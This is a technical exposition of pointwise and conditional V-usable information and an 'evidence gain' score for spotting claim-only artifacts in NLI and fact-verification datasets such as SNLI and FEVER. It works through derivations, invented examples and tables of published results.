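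In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute the score without training a model. They prompt a language model with a few solved examples followed by the new input, then compare its answer with the one it gives when the prompt has the same labels but no inputs. When they scored SNLI examples this way with GPT-3, the model got all of the lowest-scoring fifth wrong and 99.7% of the highest-scoring fifth right.

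However, the examples that GPT-3 answered correctly had an average score of 2.51 bits, well above the maximum of 1.585 for three equally frequent labels. SNLI's labels are almost equally frequent, so the probabilities GPT-3 gave them when prompted without inputs cannot have matched their frequencies. Lu and colleagues advise comparing these scores with one another and giving little weight to any single value. That seems right, because the scores don't measure bits gained over a true null model.

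Models that write their answers as text raise another problem, because a label may consist of several tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, while *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) uses the probability of the entire output. For an answer of two tokens, averaging gives half as many bits. Lu and colleagues avoid the issue by having the model answer with a number representing the label.

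All these procedures produce estimates. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to measure how much Etsy product listings reveal about an AI agent's choices. They note that with models this large, training isn't guaranteed to find the best member of the family. An estimated average can therefore fall slightly below zero, even though the true V-information cannot. Zhang and colleagues allow for such errors by treating estimates under 0.01 bits as no information.

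### High, near-zero and negative scores

A high PVI means the input made the correct label much more probable for this model. A PVI near zero means the model gave the correct label about the same probability as it would have from the label frequencies alone, either because the input contained no clues it could use or because the clues supported different labels. A negative PVI means the input made the correct label less probable.

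Negative scores are normal even for the best possible model. Suppose a dataset has three equally frequent labels, and 100 of its claims contain a certain word. Of these claims, 80 are refuted, 10 supported and 10 NEI. A model that can use only this word does best by giving REFUTED a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The 80 refuted claims then score 1.263 bits each and the other 20 score −1.737. The average is 0.663 bits, so the word is useful overall, even though it lowers the probability of the correct label for a fifth of the claims.

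Some negative scores come from wrong labels. One of the ten SNLI test examples with the lowest PVI for BERT has a premise that describes a laughing woman and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing". Annotators mislabeled it as entailment, and its PVI is −7.903. But the example with the lowest PVI, −9.966, has a defensible label. Its premise is "Twenty five people are marching", its hypothesis is "A man plays the trombone on the sidewalk", and its label is neutral. BERT gave that label a probability of about one in 3,000.

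Ethayarajh and colleagues found that examples BERT labelled correctly scored higher on average than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 bits on MultiNLI (a similar dataset with more varied texts) and 2.45 bits on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In all three datasets, BERT's answers changed from mostly wrong to mostly right at a score of about 0.5 bits. They see this consistency as an advantage over accuracy, which is hard to compare between datasets with different labels.

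However, for datasets with three equally frequent labels, much of this regularity follows from arithmetic. The model always predicts a label if its probability is above one half (a PVI above 0.585 bits) and never predicts it if its probability is below one third (a PVI below zero), so the change has to happen between 0 and 0.585 bits.

The threshold does not carry over to data with unequal labels. In FEVER's training set, about 55% of claims are supported and 20% refuted, so the null model's surprisal is 0.86 bits for SUPPORTED and 2.32 bits for REFUTED. If a full-input model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, a supported claim scores 0.71 bits and a refuted one 2.17, only because the null model gives REFUTED a lower probability. A supported claim can have a negative score even when the model classifies it correctly. For example, if the model chooses SUPPORTED with a probability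 of 0.52, the PVI is −0.08 bits. Training the null model on equally frequent labels therefore makes scores easier to compare across labels.

A score also depends on the example's dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention the review "That was great!", which would probably have a different PVI in a collection of restaurant reviews than in one of film reviews. Similarly, a model trained on FEVER can learn that claims containing "yet to" are usually REFUTED, but a model trained on VitaminC's invented edits cannot, because each claim there appears with both labels. PVI describes an example relative to a dataset and a family of models, although for SNLI it changes little between similar models or training runs.

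### Keeping only part of the input

A high PVI does not show which part of the input helped. To find out, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the inputs so that only one kind of information remained, trained a new g′ on them, and recalculated PVI. The null model does not need retraining because the labels are unchanged. They tried four transformations on SNLI, where the premise corresponds to the evidence in claim verification and the hypothesis to the claim. The table gives the mean PVI in bits for BERT.

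| Input | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.309 | 1.064 | 1.188 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.224 | 0.984 | 1.130 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.585 | 0.553 | 0.573 |
| Premise only | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.032 |
| Only words that occur in both | 0.298 | 0.177 | 0.415 |

The hypothesis alone provides about half of the usable information, although the label is supposed to describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The correct label typically gets a probability of about 0.33 without any input, 0.50 with the hypothesis and 0.76 with both sentences. This agrees with the earlier finding that classifiers can label much of SNLI from the hypothesis alone. The three classes also have similar scores, so the artifacts are not limited to negations in contradictions.

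The premise alone doesn't help predict the label, because SNLI's annotators wrote hypotheses for all three labels from the same premise. But adding the premise to the hypothesis raises average PVI by about 0.6 bits. A model can use this extra information only by comparing the two sentences, which is what the dataset was meant to test. Replacing the null model with one trained only on hypotheses (or claims) would measure this contribution directly.

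The small negative values for the premise are possible, even though V-information cannot be negative, because they are averages over a single class, while g′ and the null model were trained on all three classes. A model trained only on contradictions would always answer "contradiction", with or without an input, so the V-information for that class would be zero. Averages by class still help show where a kind of information is useful.

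Shuffling the words removes only about 6% of the information BERT can use, so classifying SNLI examples rarely depends on who did what to whom. The words that occur in both sentences are most useful for identifying entailment, because the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from another is to reuse its words. Zhang and colleagues repeated this test with T5, another language model, and found 0.289 bits of usable information in the shared words, compared with 0.969 bits in the full input.

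The transformations show how much a model can learn from part of the input, but people have to decide whether it should be able to. Ethayarajh and colleagues took a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words. Of the original 0.724 bits, 0.490 remained. Some of that information is legitimate, because slurs are evidence of hate speech. Zhang and colleagues found an even larger share with a different model and word list, and they worry that a model could score well on such data without learning to recognise subtler hate speech. The decision is easier in claim verification because the verdict is supposed to depend on the evidence, so a claim whose wording reveals the verdict is a fault in the dataset.

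Ethayarajh and colleagues also advise against comparing different transformations of a single example. They consider it safer to apply the same transformation to two examples and compare those scores. One example labeled neutral pairs the premise "Little kids play a game of running around a pole" with the hypothesis "The kids are fighting outside". Shuffling the words raises this example's PVI, although it lowers the average for the dataset. The scores come from separately trained models, each fitted to the dataset as a whole, so a difference on one example may reflect how the models differ instead of what the transformation removed.

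### Removing one word at a time

Training a new model for every word in the vocabulary would take far too long. To find out which words matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead keep the trained model g′ and delete one token from the inputs. For a token t and a class C, they take the set D of all examples in that class that contain t, and calculate the average loss:

(1 / |D|) · Σ ( log2 g′[x](y) − log2 g′[x without t](y) )

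This is the average fall in PVI when the token is removed. The null model's term is the same before and after, so it cancels.

Deleting "Nobody" from SNLI's contradictions lowers their pointwise V-information by 7.258 bits on average, compared with 4.898 for "not" and 4.458 for "no". A drop of 7.258 bits means the probability of the correct label typically falls to about 1/150 of its original value. "Sleeping" (2.293) and "cat" (2.092) rank lower among contradictions, and "tall" (4.246) ranks first among neutral examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* had already found many of these words by counting how often each word occurs with each label. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) used another leave-one-out measure on SNLI, and "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction that contained it.

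Keeping the same model has a drawback, because g′ never saw sentences with missing words during training. O'Connor and Andreas measured this effect in language models that predict the next word of a Wikipedia article. When they trained a model on texts with only the nouns left in the earlier part, it lost only 20% of the usable information in that part. Making such deletions only at evaluation worsened the predictions much more. Some of a word's apparent importance may therefore come from how unusual the sentence is without it.

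Deleting a word can also change which label is correct. Deleting "not" turns the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping" into "The man is sleeping", and a model that reads the premise and hypothesis properly should change its answer. Similarly, if the premise mentions a man outside but not his height, "A tall man is outside" may be neutral, while "A man is outside" follows from the premise. A large loss shows that the model relies on the word, but that reliance may be legitimate. The word "not" is also among the top ten words for entailment, at 2.111 bits, and "sleeping" is on the lists for both entailment and contradiction.

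Data and models that leave out the premise give stronger evidence of an artifact. Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main features that a hypothesis-only model associates with contradiction. That model has no premise to check the words against, so it must be using them as cues. A full-input model may do both, and the 7.258 bits for "Nobody" do not separate the loss due to the cue from the loss due to the change in meaning.

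## Measuring what the evidence adds to the claim

Ordinary PVI can't show whether a claim needs its evidence, because a full-input model receives both the claim and the evidence, and a high PVI may come from either. If a model has learned that claims with "hasn't" are usually refuted, it gives REFUTED a high probability for "Southpaw hasn't been released yet", and the claim gets a high PVI whether or not the model used the evidence.

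The null model accounts only for label frequencies, so the score still includes everything the claim's wording reveals about the label. Removing that too requires a baseline model that is given the claim but not the evidence.

### Conditional V-information

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) developed the theory for another purpose, the study of probes. These are small classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal representations to see what can be predicted from them, such as each word's part of speech. Researchers usually trained one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as the word in isolation, and subtracted one score from the other.

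In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives an invented example in which subtracting a baseline probe's accuracy from a second probe's accuracy understates what a representation adds. The baseline probe receives each word in isolation. It labels 75% of the words in a sentence correctly and misses one use of "record", which can be a noun or a verb. The second probe receives a representation that encodes only the unusual cases, and it scores 25%. The subtraction gives −50 points, although the representation contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Giving the second probe the isolated words as well corrects the error. It then scores 100%, so the representation contributes 25 points.

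Evidence such as "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" neither supports nor refutes anything until there is a claim to compare it with. Its contribution therefore has to be measured with the claim present. In the SNLI scores that Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained with BERT, subtracting the hypothesis score from the score for both sentences shows that the premise adds 0.6 bits. Subtracting the hypothesis score from the score for the premise alone gives −0.57 bits, which wrongly suggests that the premise is worse than useless.

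For claims C, evidence E and labels Y, the definitions are as follows (with "mean" for the average over the data, because E now stands for the evidence):

H_V(Y | C) = inf over f in V of mean[ −log2 f[C, ∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y | C, E) = inf over f in V of mean[ −log2 f[C, E](Y) ]

I_V(E → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, E)

The last quantity is the conditional V-information, the average number of bits that the evidence adds once the claim is known. The symbol ∅ replaces the missing evidence. Hewitt and colleagues use a vector of zeros for it, but they note that any constant works and that the model can also be trained on the baseline alone. With text, leaving the evidence out is enough.

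Conditional V-information can't be negative, for much the same reason as ordinary V-information. Hewitt and colleagues extend the condition of optional ignorance so that a model must be able to ignore any part of its input while still using the rest. The best full-input model then does at least as well as the best claim-only model, since it could ignore the evidence. A network with a random, frozen first layer may not meet the condition, because that layer mixes the parts of the input before the network can discard one.

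Changing the baseline can change a finding. In the language model ELMo, the first layer seemed to hold clearly more usable information about parts of speech than the second (0.20 bits versus 0.16). When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the words themselves, the figures became 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from what the words already revealed. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the method to their tweets and found that 0.482 of the 0.490 bits in the potentially offensive words remain after conditioning on whether the tweet's sentiment is positive, negative or neutral, so the words are not just a sign of a negative tone.

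### Splitting a claim's score in two

The version for a single example uses the same subtraction. Let g′ be the full-input model and g_c the claim-only model. The evidence gain of a claim c with evidence E and correct label y is

evidence gain = log2 g′[c, E](y) − log2 g_c[c](y)

The general name for this measure is conditional PVI. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) write it in *RECEVAL* as PVI(x → y | z), where z is the input the model has already received.

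Evidence gain and ordinary PVI fit together exactly. Start from the definition of PVI with the null model g, then add and subtract the claim-only term:

PVI(c, E → y) = log2 g′[c, E](y) − log2 g[∅](y)

= ( log2 g_c[c](y) − log2 g[∅](y) ) + ( log2 g′[c, E](y) − log2 g_c[c](y) )

= PVI(c → y) + evidence gain

The ordinary score is the PVI of the claim alone plus the evidence gain. Three invented claims illustrate this split. The null model assigns each label a probability of 1/3, and the other columns show the probability of the correct label and the scores in bits.

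| Claim | Probability, claim only | Probability, claim and evidence | PVI of the claim alone | Evidence gain | Ordinary PVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.263 | 0.170 | 1.433 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.070 | 1.363 | 1.433 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | −1.737 | 0.138 | −1.599 |

Claims A and B have the same ordinary PVI, but the model needs the evidence only for B. For A, the wording alone raises the probability of the correct label from 0.33 to 0.80, and the evidence adds little. For B, the wording barely helps, and almost all of the increase comes from the evidence. The evidence adds about as little for claim C as for A, but C's wording doesn't give the verdict away, since the claim-only model gets it badly wrong.

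The identity holds for any three models, however badly trained, because the claim-only term cancels, so it can't be used to check the models. If a weak claim-only model missed the cue in claim A and gave the correct label a probability of 0.40, the claim alone would score 0.263 bits and the evidence gain would be 1.170 bits. The total would still be 1.433 bits, but about one bit that belongs to the wording would be attributed to the evidence, which is how a poor claim-only model makes a benchmark look better than it is.

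The null model's starting point differs by label. This affects the PVI of the claim alone but not the evidence gain, because the null model doesn't appear in the gain.

### When to suspect a claim

The examples suggest that a claim is suspect when the claim-only model is confidently right and the evidence gain is small. A small gain alone isn't enough, since that test would also flag claim C.

Much of the rule follows from a limit on the gain. The full-input model can't give the correct label a probability above 1, so

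evidence gain ≤ −log2 g_c[c](y)

The right-hand side is the surprise that remains after reading the claim. It is 0.32 bits for claim A, 1.51 for B and 3.32 for C. The evidence for A could therefore not have scored much, whatever it contained. The evidence for C added almost nothing, although it could have added much more.

Requiring a small gain therefore excludes fewer claims than one might expect. Suppose the rule counts the claim-only model as confidently right at a probability of 0.80 or more. The gain is then at most 0.32 bits, so any cut-off above that excludes no claims. A stricter cut-off can treat two claims differently even when their wording is equally revealing. At 0.2 bits, a claim stays flagged if the evidence raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90, but is cleared if the evidence raises it to 0.95, a gain of 0.248 bits. The gain is more useful for excluding claims where it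 is far below zero, because these have a different problem.

| Claim-only model | Evidence gain | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | Near zero | The claim can be judged without the evidence |
| Confidently right | Clearly negative | The evidence misled the full-input model, or doesn't fit the label |
| Unsure or wrong | Large | The evidence is needed, and the model used it |
| Unsure or wrong | Near zero or negative | The claim is hard for the model, or its label or evidence is faulty |

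Because of this limit, the gain from evidence cannot be large when the claim-only model is already confidently correct. In intermediate cases, the wording and the evidence both help. For example, the probability of the correct label might rise from 0.33 to 0.60 with the claim alone, then to 0.95 with the evidence.

Among the claims with a large gain, the most valuable are probably those where a cue points to the wrong verdict. For example, if a supported claim contains "did not", the claim-only model might give SUPPORTED a probability of 0.10 and the full-input model 0.90. The claim alone then scores −1.737 bits and the evidence adds 3.170, for an ordinary PVI of 1.433, the same as A and B. A model that relies on the cue gets this claim wrong, so the claim tests whether a model uses the evidence, as the benchmark intends.

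The gain, like PVI, can be negative for a single claim even when the average is positive. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.80 to 0.40 when the model reads the evidence, the gain is −1 bit. The evidence may belong to another claim, the label may be wrong for that evidence, or the model may have misread it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports accuracies that resemble both a small gain and a negative one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly from the claim alone, 87.3% with the correct evidence and 38.1% with evidence from a simple keyword search. The correct evidence raised the number of correct verdicts by four. Some of the wrong answers after the search may have been reasonable, since "not enough information" is the right verdict on a passage that doesn't settle the claim.

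Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a claim-only probability of 0.79 means much the same as one of 0.81. A stricter threshold flags fewer, more obvious cases. Choosing 0.80 also assumes that the model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns that probability, which is often untrue of neural networks. It seems best to count the flagged claims at several thresholds and check whether the conclusion holds.

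Unless the models were trained on equally frequent labels, the rule should also require the PVI of the claim alone to be well above zero. If 80% of the claims in a dataset are refuted, a claim-only model that has learned nothing about wording still gives REFUTED a probability of 0.80 every time. Each refuted claim would then look like one that the model can confidently judge, even though it contains no cue. The PVI of the claim alone is zero for all of these claims, so the extra condition excludes them.

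### Scoring every claim in a benchmark

Splitting the data into parts, as in the study of Reddit moderators, gives every claim scores from models that never trained on it. This is called cross-fitting, and with it the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Fix the inputs. Every claim needs a label and some evidence, including NEI claims, for which a dataset such as FEVER supplies none. If the labels are uneven, either balance the training data or keep the extra condition on the PVI of the claim alone.
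2. Split the claims into five parts. Put all copies of a claim in the same part, along with claims about the same page or event.
3. Set one part aside. On the other four, train a full-input model and a claim-only model from the same pretrained model, and calculate the label frequencies to serve as the null model. Keep back some of the training claims to decide when to stop.
4. For each claim in the part set aside, record the probability that each model gives to the correct label.
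5. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
6. For each claim, calculate the PVI of the claim alone and the evidence gain.
7. Average the gains to estimate the conditional V-information. If the average is clearly below zero, the full-input model has failed to learn something that the claim-only model did, and the single scores are not worth interpreting.
8. Flag the claims where the claim-only probability is above the chosen threshold and the gain is near zero, then read a sample of them.

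Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply the partial-input half of this procedure to benchmarks that ask questions about images and videos. They split a benchmark's test questions into five parts and train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on only the text of four. For a multiple-choice question in the fifth part, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This takes 36 minutes on one GPU for a benchmark of 5,130 questions. They have no counterpart to the evidence gain and treat a high text-only score alone as grounds for suspicion. Given the limit on the gain, they lose little by omitting it, except that they can't tell when the image made the answer worse.

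Training on the test questions isn't cheating here, because researchers use the resulting models only to inspect the benchmark. It also finds patterns that a separate training set might not share, such as those created by how the designers filtered the test questions. Brown and colleagues compare each score with the same model's score before this training, which helps separate the model's prior knowledge from what it learned from the benchmark's patterns. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7.

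The result depends on how the data are split. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene on the same side of the split, a simpler text-only model's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, so part of its original score came from facts about scenes that appeared on both sides. The language model's gain fell less, from 17.9 points to 17.0. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results on both kinds of split.

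Claim verification has a stronger reason to keep copies of the same claim on one side of the split. If the supported copy of a VitaminC claim is in the training data and the refuted copy is held out, a claim-only model that memorised the supported copy will assign a probability near zero to the refuted copy's correct label. The split alone would then give the refuted copy a very low claim-only score and a very large evidence gain.

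### Tests for a whole dataset

Zhang and colleagues turn comparisons of this kind into pass-or-fail tests, modelled on software unit tests. Each test checks whether an estimate of V-information is above or below a small tolerance ε. The ten tests form five opposite pairs and involve the whole input X, a feature Φ of it, and the complement Φ′, which is everything in X except the feature. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the tests to claim verification, but they fit that task closely if the claim is treated as the feature and the evidence as the complement.

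| Tests (above ε / below ε) | Quantity | With the claim as the feature | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability / unviability | I_V(X → Y) | What claim and evidence reveal together | Above ε |
| Applicability / inapplicability | I_V(Φ → Y) | What the claim reveals alone | Below ε |
| Non-exclusivity / exclusivity | I_V(Φ′ → Y) | What the evidence reveals alone | Below ε |
| Insufficiency / sufficiency | I_V(X → Y), given Φ | What the evidence adds to the claim | Above ε |
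| Necessity / redundancy | I_V(X → Y), given Φ′ | What the claim adds to the evidence | Above ε |

The insufficiency test uses the average evidence gain. With the tolerance of 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues use, the test is very easy to pass. FEVER would surely pass it, because full-input models score about 27 points higher than claim-only models there. FEVER would just as surely fail the inapplicability test, which is the one that reveals the artifact.

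The tolerance can also decide whether a test passes. In the dataset of offensive tweets, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.563 bits in the offensive words alone. They report that an insufficiency test for these words passes with a tolerance of 0.01 but fails with 0.1, and they consider 0.1 valid for anyone who wants to ensure that no single feature dominates.

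Zhang and colleagues' longest example uses a dataset of paired Reddit comments, where a model has to predict which comment readers preferred. The comments contain 0.117 bits of usable information about the preference. The difference in length contains 0.066 bits, and the text adds 0.069 to that. These add up to 0.135 instead of 0.117, which seems to break the identity. The likely explanation is that they estimated the addition with a model that received both the length difference and the text, but estimated the total with a model that received only the text. Giving the model the length directly may have made it easier to use, and training noise may account for some of the gap. Claims don't have this problem because the full-input model already receives the claim word for word, so the same model can be used for both calculations.

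Zhang and colleagues also plotted individual pairs of comments by two scores, the PVI of the length difference and the PVI that the text adds to it. Length alone predicted the preference correctly for pairs where the length score was fairly high and the text added close to nothing. This is the closest published match to the rule for suspect claims. Part of the pattern is built in, though, because a high length score means that the length-based model already gave the correct answer a high probability, which leaves the text little to add.

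Tests of averages can't replace scores for individual claims. An average evidence gain of 0.5 bits could mean that the evidence adds half a bit to every claim, or that it adds one bit to half of them and nothing to the rest. The insufficiency test gives the same result in both cases.

### Explanations measured against a baseline

Researchers who evaluate written explanations similarly want to know whether an explanation adds anything to the question it explains, and they have tried several baselines.

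Prasad and colleagues score each step in a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the final answer once the model has the earlier steps. A chain's score is that of its least informative step. When they inserted irrelevant sentences into chains from a dataset of deductive reasoning, their score correlated at 0.67 with the presence of such a sentence, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier measure. It did worse than the best earlier measure at detecting steps that repeat an earlier one word for word, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.83. *Chart-RVR* (2025) scores explanations of charts in a similar way but requires no training. It compares the probability that one large model assigns to the correct answer with and without the explanation. Ordinary step-by-step explanations often made the correct answer less probable.

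*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter baseline. An explanation can make the answer easy to predict just by repeating it, so the paper compares each explanation with a vacuous one that combines the question and answer in one sentence. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, g′, receives only this sentence, b, and another, g, receives both b and the real explanation, r. The score for the answer y is log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y). A positive score means the explanation adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer.

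Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation for a wrong answer can score well if it supports that answer. The same is true of evidence gain, because it measures support for the label in the dataset. If that label is wrong, evidence that correctly contradicts it lowers the score.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that a baseline containing the answer leaves almost no uncertainty for an explanation to remove, which is an extreme case of the limit on the gain. They use the question alone as the baseline and try to remove wording that gives away the answer from the explanation. A small model first finds words in the explanations that predict the answer on their own. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and the final model trains on all the versions with a penalty for relying on anything that varies between them.

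They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each require several facts to answer. For a question about Chuck Norris and horses, the human-written explanation states that Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. The giveaway is "The answer is True." The scores below are averages in natural-logarithm units, in which an even choice between true and false has an uncertainty of 0.693. The first column is plain conditional V-information, with the question as the baseline.

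| Explanation | Plain | RORA | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

The plain measure gives a bare statement of the answer almost the maximum score, more than five times the score of the relevant facts. REV also ranks the bare answer first, presumably because "The answer is True" is easier for a model to use than the restated question. Only RORA scores both explanations that contain the facts well above the two that don't.

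Evidence gain is the plain measure with the claim replacing the question and the evidence replacing the explanation. It removes what the claim alone reveals about the verdict, but a passage that states the verdict would still score high, just as the bare answer does when it is used as the explanation.

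## What the scores show on fact-verification datasets

Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023), in *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*, calculated PVI for claims from FEVER. They wanted to build fact-checking systems for languages with little annotated data, so they generated the training claims automatically and used PVI to compare them with claims written by people.

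The scores cover FEVER-NLI, its Czech translation, and a group of datasets in Czech, English, Polish and Slovak generated with QACG (Question Answering for Claim Generation). FEVER-NLI is a version of FEVER that pairs every claim, including the NEI claims, with a text. QACG picks a name or date in a passage, generates a question with that answer, and turns the question and answer into a claim. Substituting a wrong answer produces a refuted claim, and pairing a claim with a passage that lacks the answer makes it NEI.

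For each dataset, Drchal and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on claims with their evidence. Their baseline was a null model with empty inputs. They scored only held-out test examples and did not use cross-fitting, so most of each dataset has no scores.

They also corrected the models' confidence with temperature scaling. A classifier produces a number z for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant T, chosen so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right:

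p(l) = exp(z_l / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the labels, so accuracy does not change, but average PVI can change a lot. Suppose an overconfident model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.998 and the other two 0.001 each. With T = 2, the chosen label gets 0.94 and the others 0.03 each. If the null model gives each label one third, PVI is 1.50 bits instead of 1.58 when the chosen label is correct, and −3.5 instead of −8.4 when it is wrong. Without scaling, a few confident mistakes could dominate the average.

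Drchal and colleagues reported that on English FEVER-NLI, the mean PVI was 0.43 bits for SUPPORTED, 1.78 for REFUTED and 1.12 for NEI, and 9.5% of the scores were negative. They concluded that refuted claims were the easiest and attributed this to negation cues.

### How label frequency limits the averages

FEVER has such cues, but the scores are weak evidence for them. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a model must extract some information from the input to correctly predict any label except the most common one. If 61% of examples are SUPPORTED, a model that has learned nothing from the text still chooses SUPPORTED, so it labels every supported claim correctly, and each of those claims has a PVI of exactly zero.

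The null model gives a label the same probability π every time, so the mean PVI of a class is

mean PVI = −log2 π − (mean surprise of the correct label, given the input)

Surprise cannot be negative, so the mean cannot exceed −log2 π. This maximum is low for common labels and high for rare ones.

The overall results for English FEVER-NLI are consistent with a test set of about 61% SUPPORTED, 24% REFUTED and 15% NEI. If the null model learned the same frequencies, the maximum PVI is 0.71 bits for SUPPORTED, 2.06 for REFUTED and 2.74 for NEI. Subtracting each class's mean PVI from its maximum gives the mean surprisal of the correct label when the model has the claim and the evidence. The last column converts this into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct label.

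| Label | Mean PVI | Maximum | Remaining surprise | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| REFUTED | 1.78 | 2.06 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| NEI | 1.12 | 2.74 | 1.62 | 0.33 |

Refuted claims score 1.35 bits higher than supported claims in both mean and maximum. The model is about equally sure of the right answer in both classes, and the gap arises because it gives REFUTED a lower probability than SUPPORTED without the input. NEI is clearly the hardest class, although its score falls between the other two.

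Label frequency also affects the share of negative scores. A supported claim can score below zero even when the model labels it correctly, and a refuted claim can score above zero even when the model labels it incorrectly. The 9.5% is therefore not an error rate, and comparing the share between classes would be misleading in the same way as comparing the means.

### Checking the label frequencies

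These calculations depend on the null model's label frequencies, which come from the training data, while the 61%, 24% and 15% describe the test data. FEVER's training claims are 55% SUPPORTED, 20% REFUTED and 25% NEI (35,639 claims). FEVER-NLI has more training examples than FEVER has training claims, probably because many claims have several sets of evidence and appear once with each. The Hugging Face copy of FEVER-NLI, *nli_fever*, has 208,346 training examples.

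NEI claims have no evidence sets, so they probably appear once each and make up 17% of the pairs. If the remaining pairs split between SUPPORTED and REFUTED in the same proportion as the claims, those labels make up about 60% and 22% of all pairs, which is close to the mix implied by the test results. The maximums are then 0.73 bits for SUPPORTED, 2.15 for REFUTED and 2.55 for NEI.

The sizes of the other splits are harder to reconcile with an unbalanced test set. FEVER-NLI's development and test sets have 19,998 examples each, or three times 6,666, because Thorne and colleagues balanced the FEVER sets by discarding claims from the more common classes. According to Hugging Face, the official test set's labels are not available, so anyone who wants to score test examples has to take them from somewhere else. The Czech version, AI Center FEE CTU's *csfever_nli*, has 208,000 training examples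 and 10,000 each for validation and testing, which looks like the original training set plus a development set cut in half.

A random half of the balanced development set would have equal numbers of each label, so the overall mean for English would be 1.11 bits, the average of the three class means. A 61/24/15 mix gives 0.86. The result for QACG-EN-F is also odd, because this dataset was generated to copy FEVER-NLI's mix of labels but has an overall mean like that of a balanced set. Drchal and colleagues may have made their English test set differently, or one of the totals may be wrong. In their separate check by human readers, the FEVER totals do not match the figures for each class, so the class figures are safer to use.

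The argument about refuted claims doesn't depend on the test set's label frequencies. If the null model had given REFUTED a probability of one third, the class's scores could not have exceeded 1.58 bits, but their reported mean is 1.78. The model must have given REFUTED a probability of 0.29 or less, so it had learned uneven frequencies. The maximum scores for REFUTED and SUPPORTED differ by 1.35 bits with the test frequencies, and by 1.43 with either the frequencies of FEVER's training claims or the estimate for FEVER-NLI's training pairs. Both differences are at least as large as the gap between the class means.

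### What is left for negation to explain

Refuted claims may be easier than supported ones even if a model is equally sure of both labels. A model trained on mostly supported claims leans towards SUPPORTED when it is unsure, so if it becomes as sure of REFUTED as of SUPPORTED, the refuted examples must have contained stronger signs of their label.

An invented dataset shows how large this effect could be. Suppose it has 1,000 examples in the same proportions, each containing a hint that names one of the three labels. In every class, the hint is right for 90% of the examples and names each wrong label for 5%, so no class is easier to recognise than another. The hint "refuted" occurs in 216 refuted examples, about 30 supported ones and about 8 NEI ones, so the best possible model gives REFUTED a probability of 0.85 when this hint is present. The same calculation gives SUPPORTED 0.97 for the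 hint "supported". The table compares the resulting class means with the measured ones and adds a version in which the hint is right 95% of the time.

| Label | Measured on FEVER-NLI | Hint right 90% of the time | Hint right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| REFUTED | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| NEI | 1.12 | 1.82 | 2.21 |

Label frequency alone produces a gap of 1.0 to 1.2 bits between REFUTED and SUPPORTED, roughly three quarters or more of the measured 1.35 bits. The remainder suggests that refuted claims are a little easier to recognise, though a difference this small could also come from how well the model happened to fit each class. The invented data also make the NEI result look worse. NEI should have had the highest mean of the three classes, but it falls short by at least 0.7 bits.

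Even the remainder doesn't have to come from negation, because ordinary PVI measures the information from the claim and the evidence together. Refuted claims whose wording contained no clue to the label could average the same 1.78 bits as refuted claims full of negation cues.

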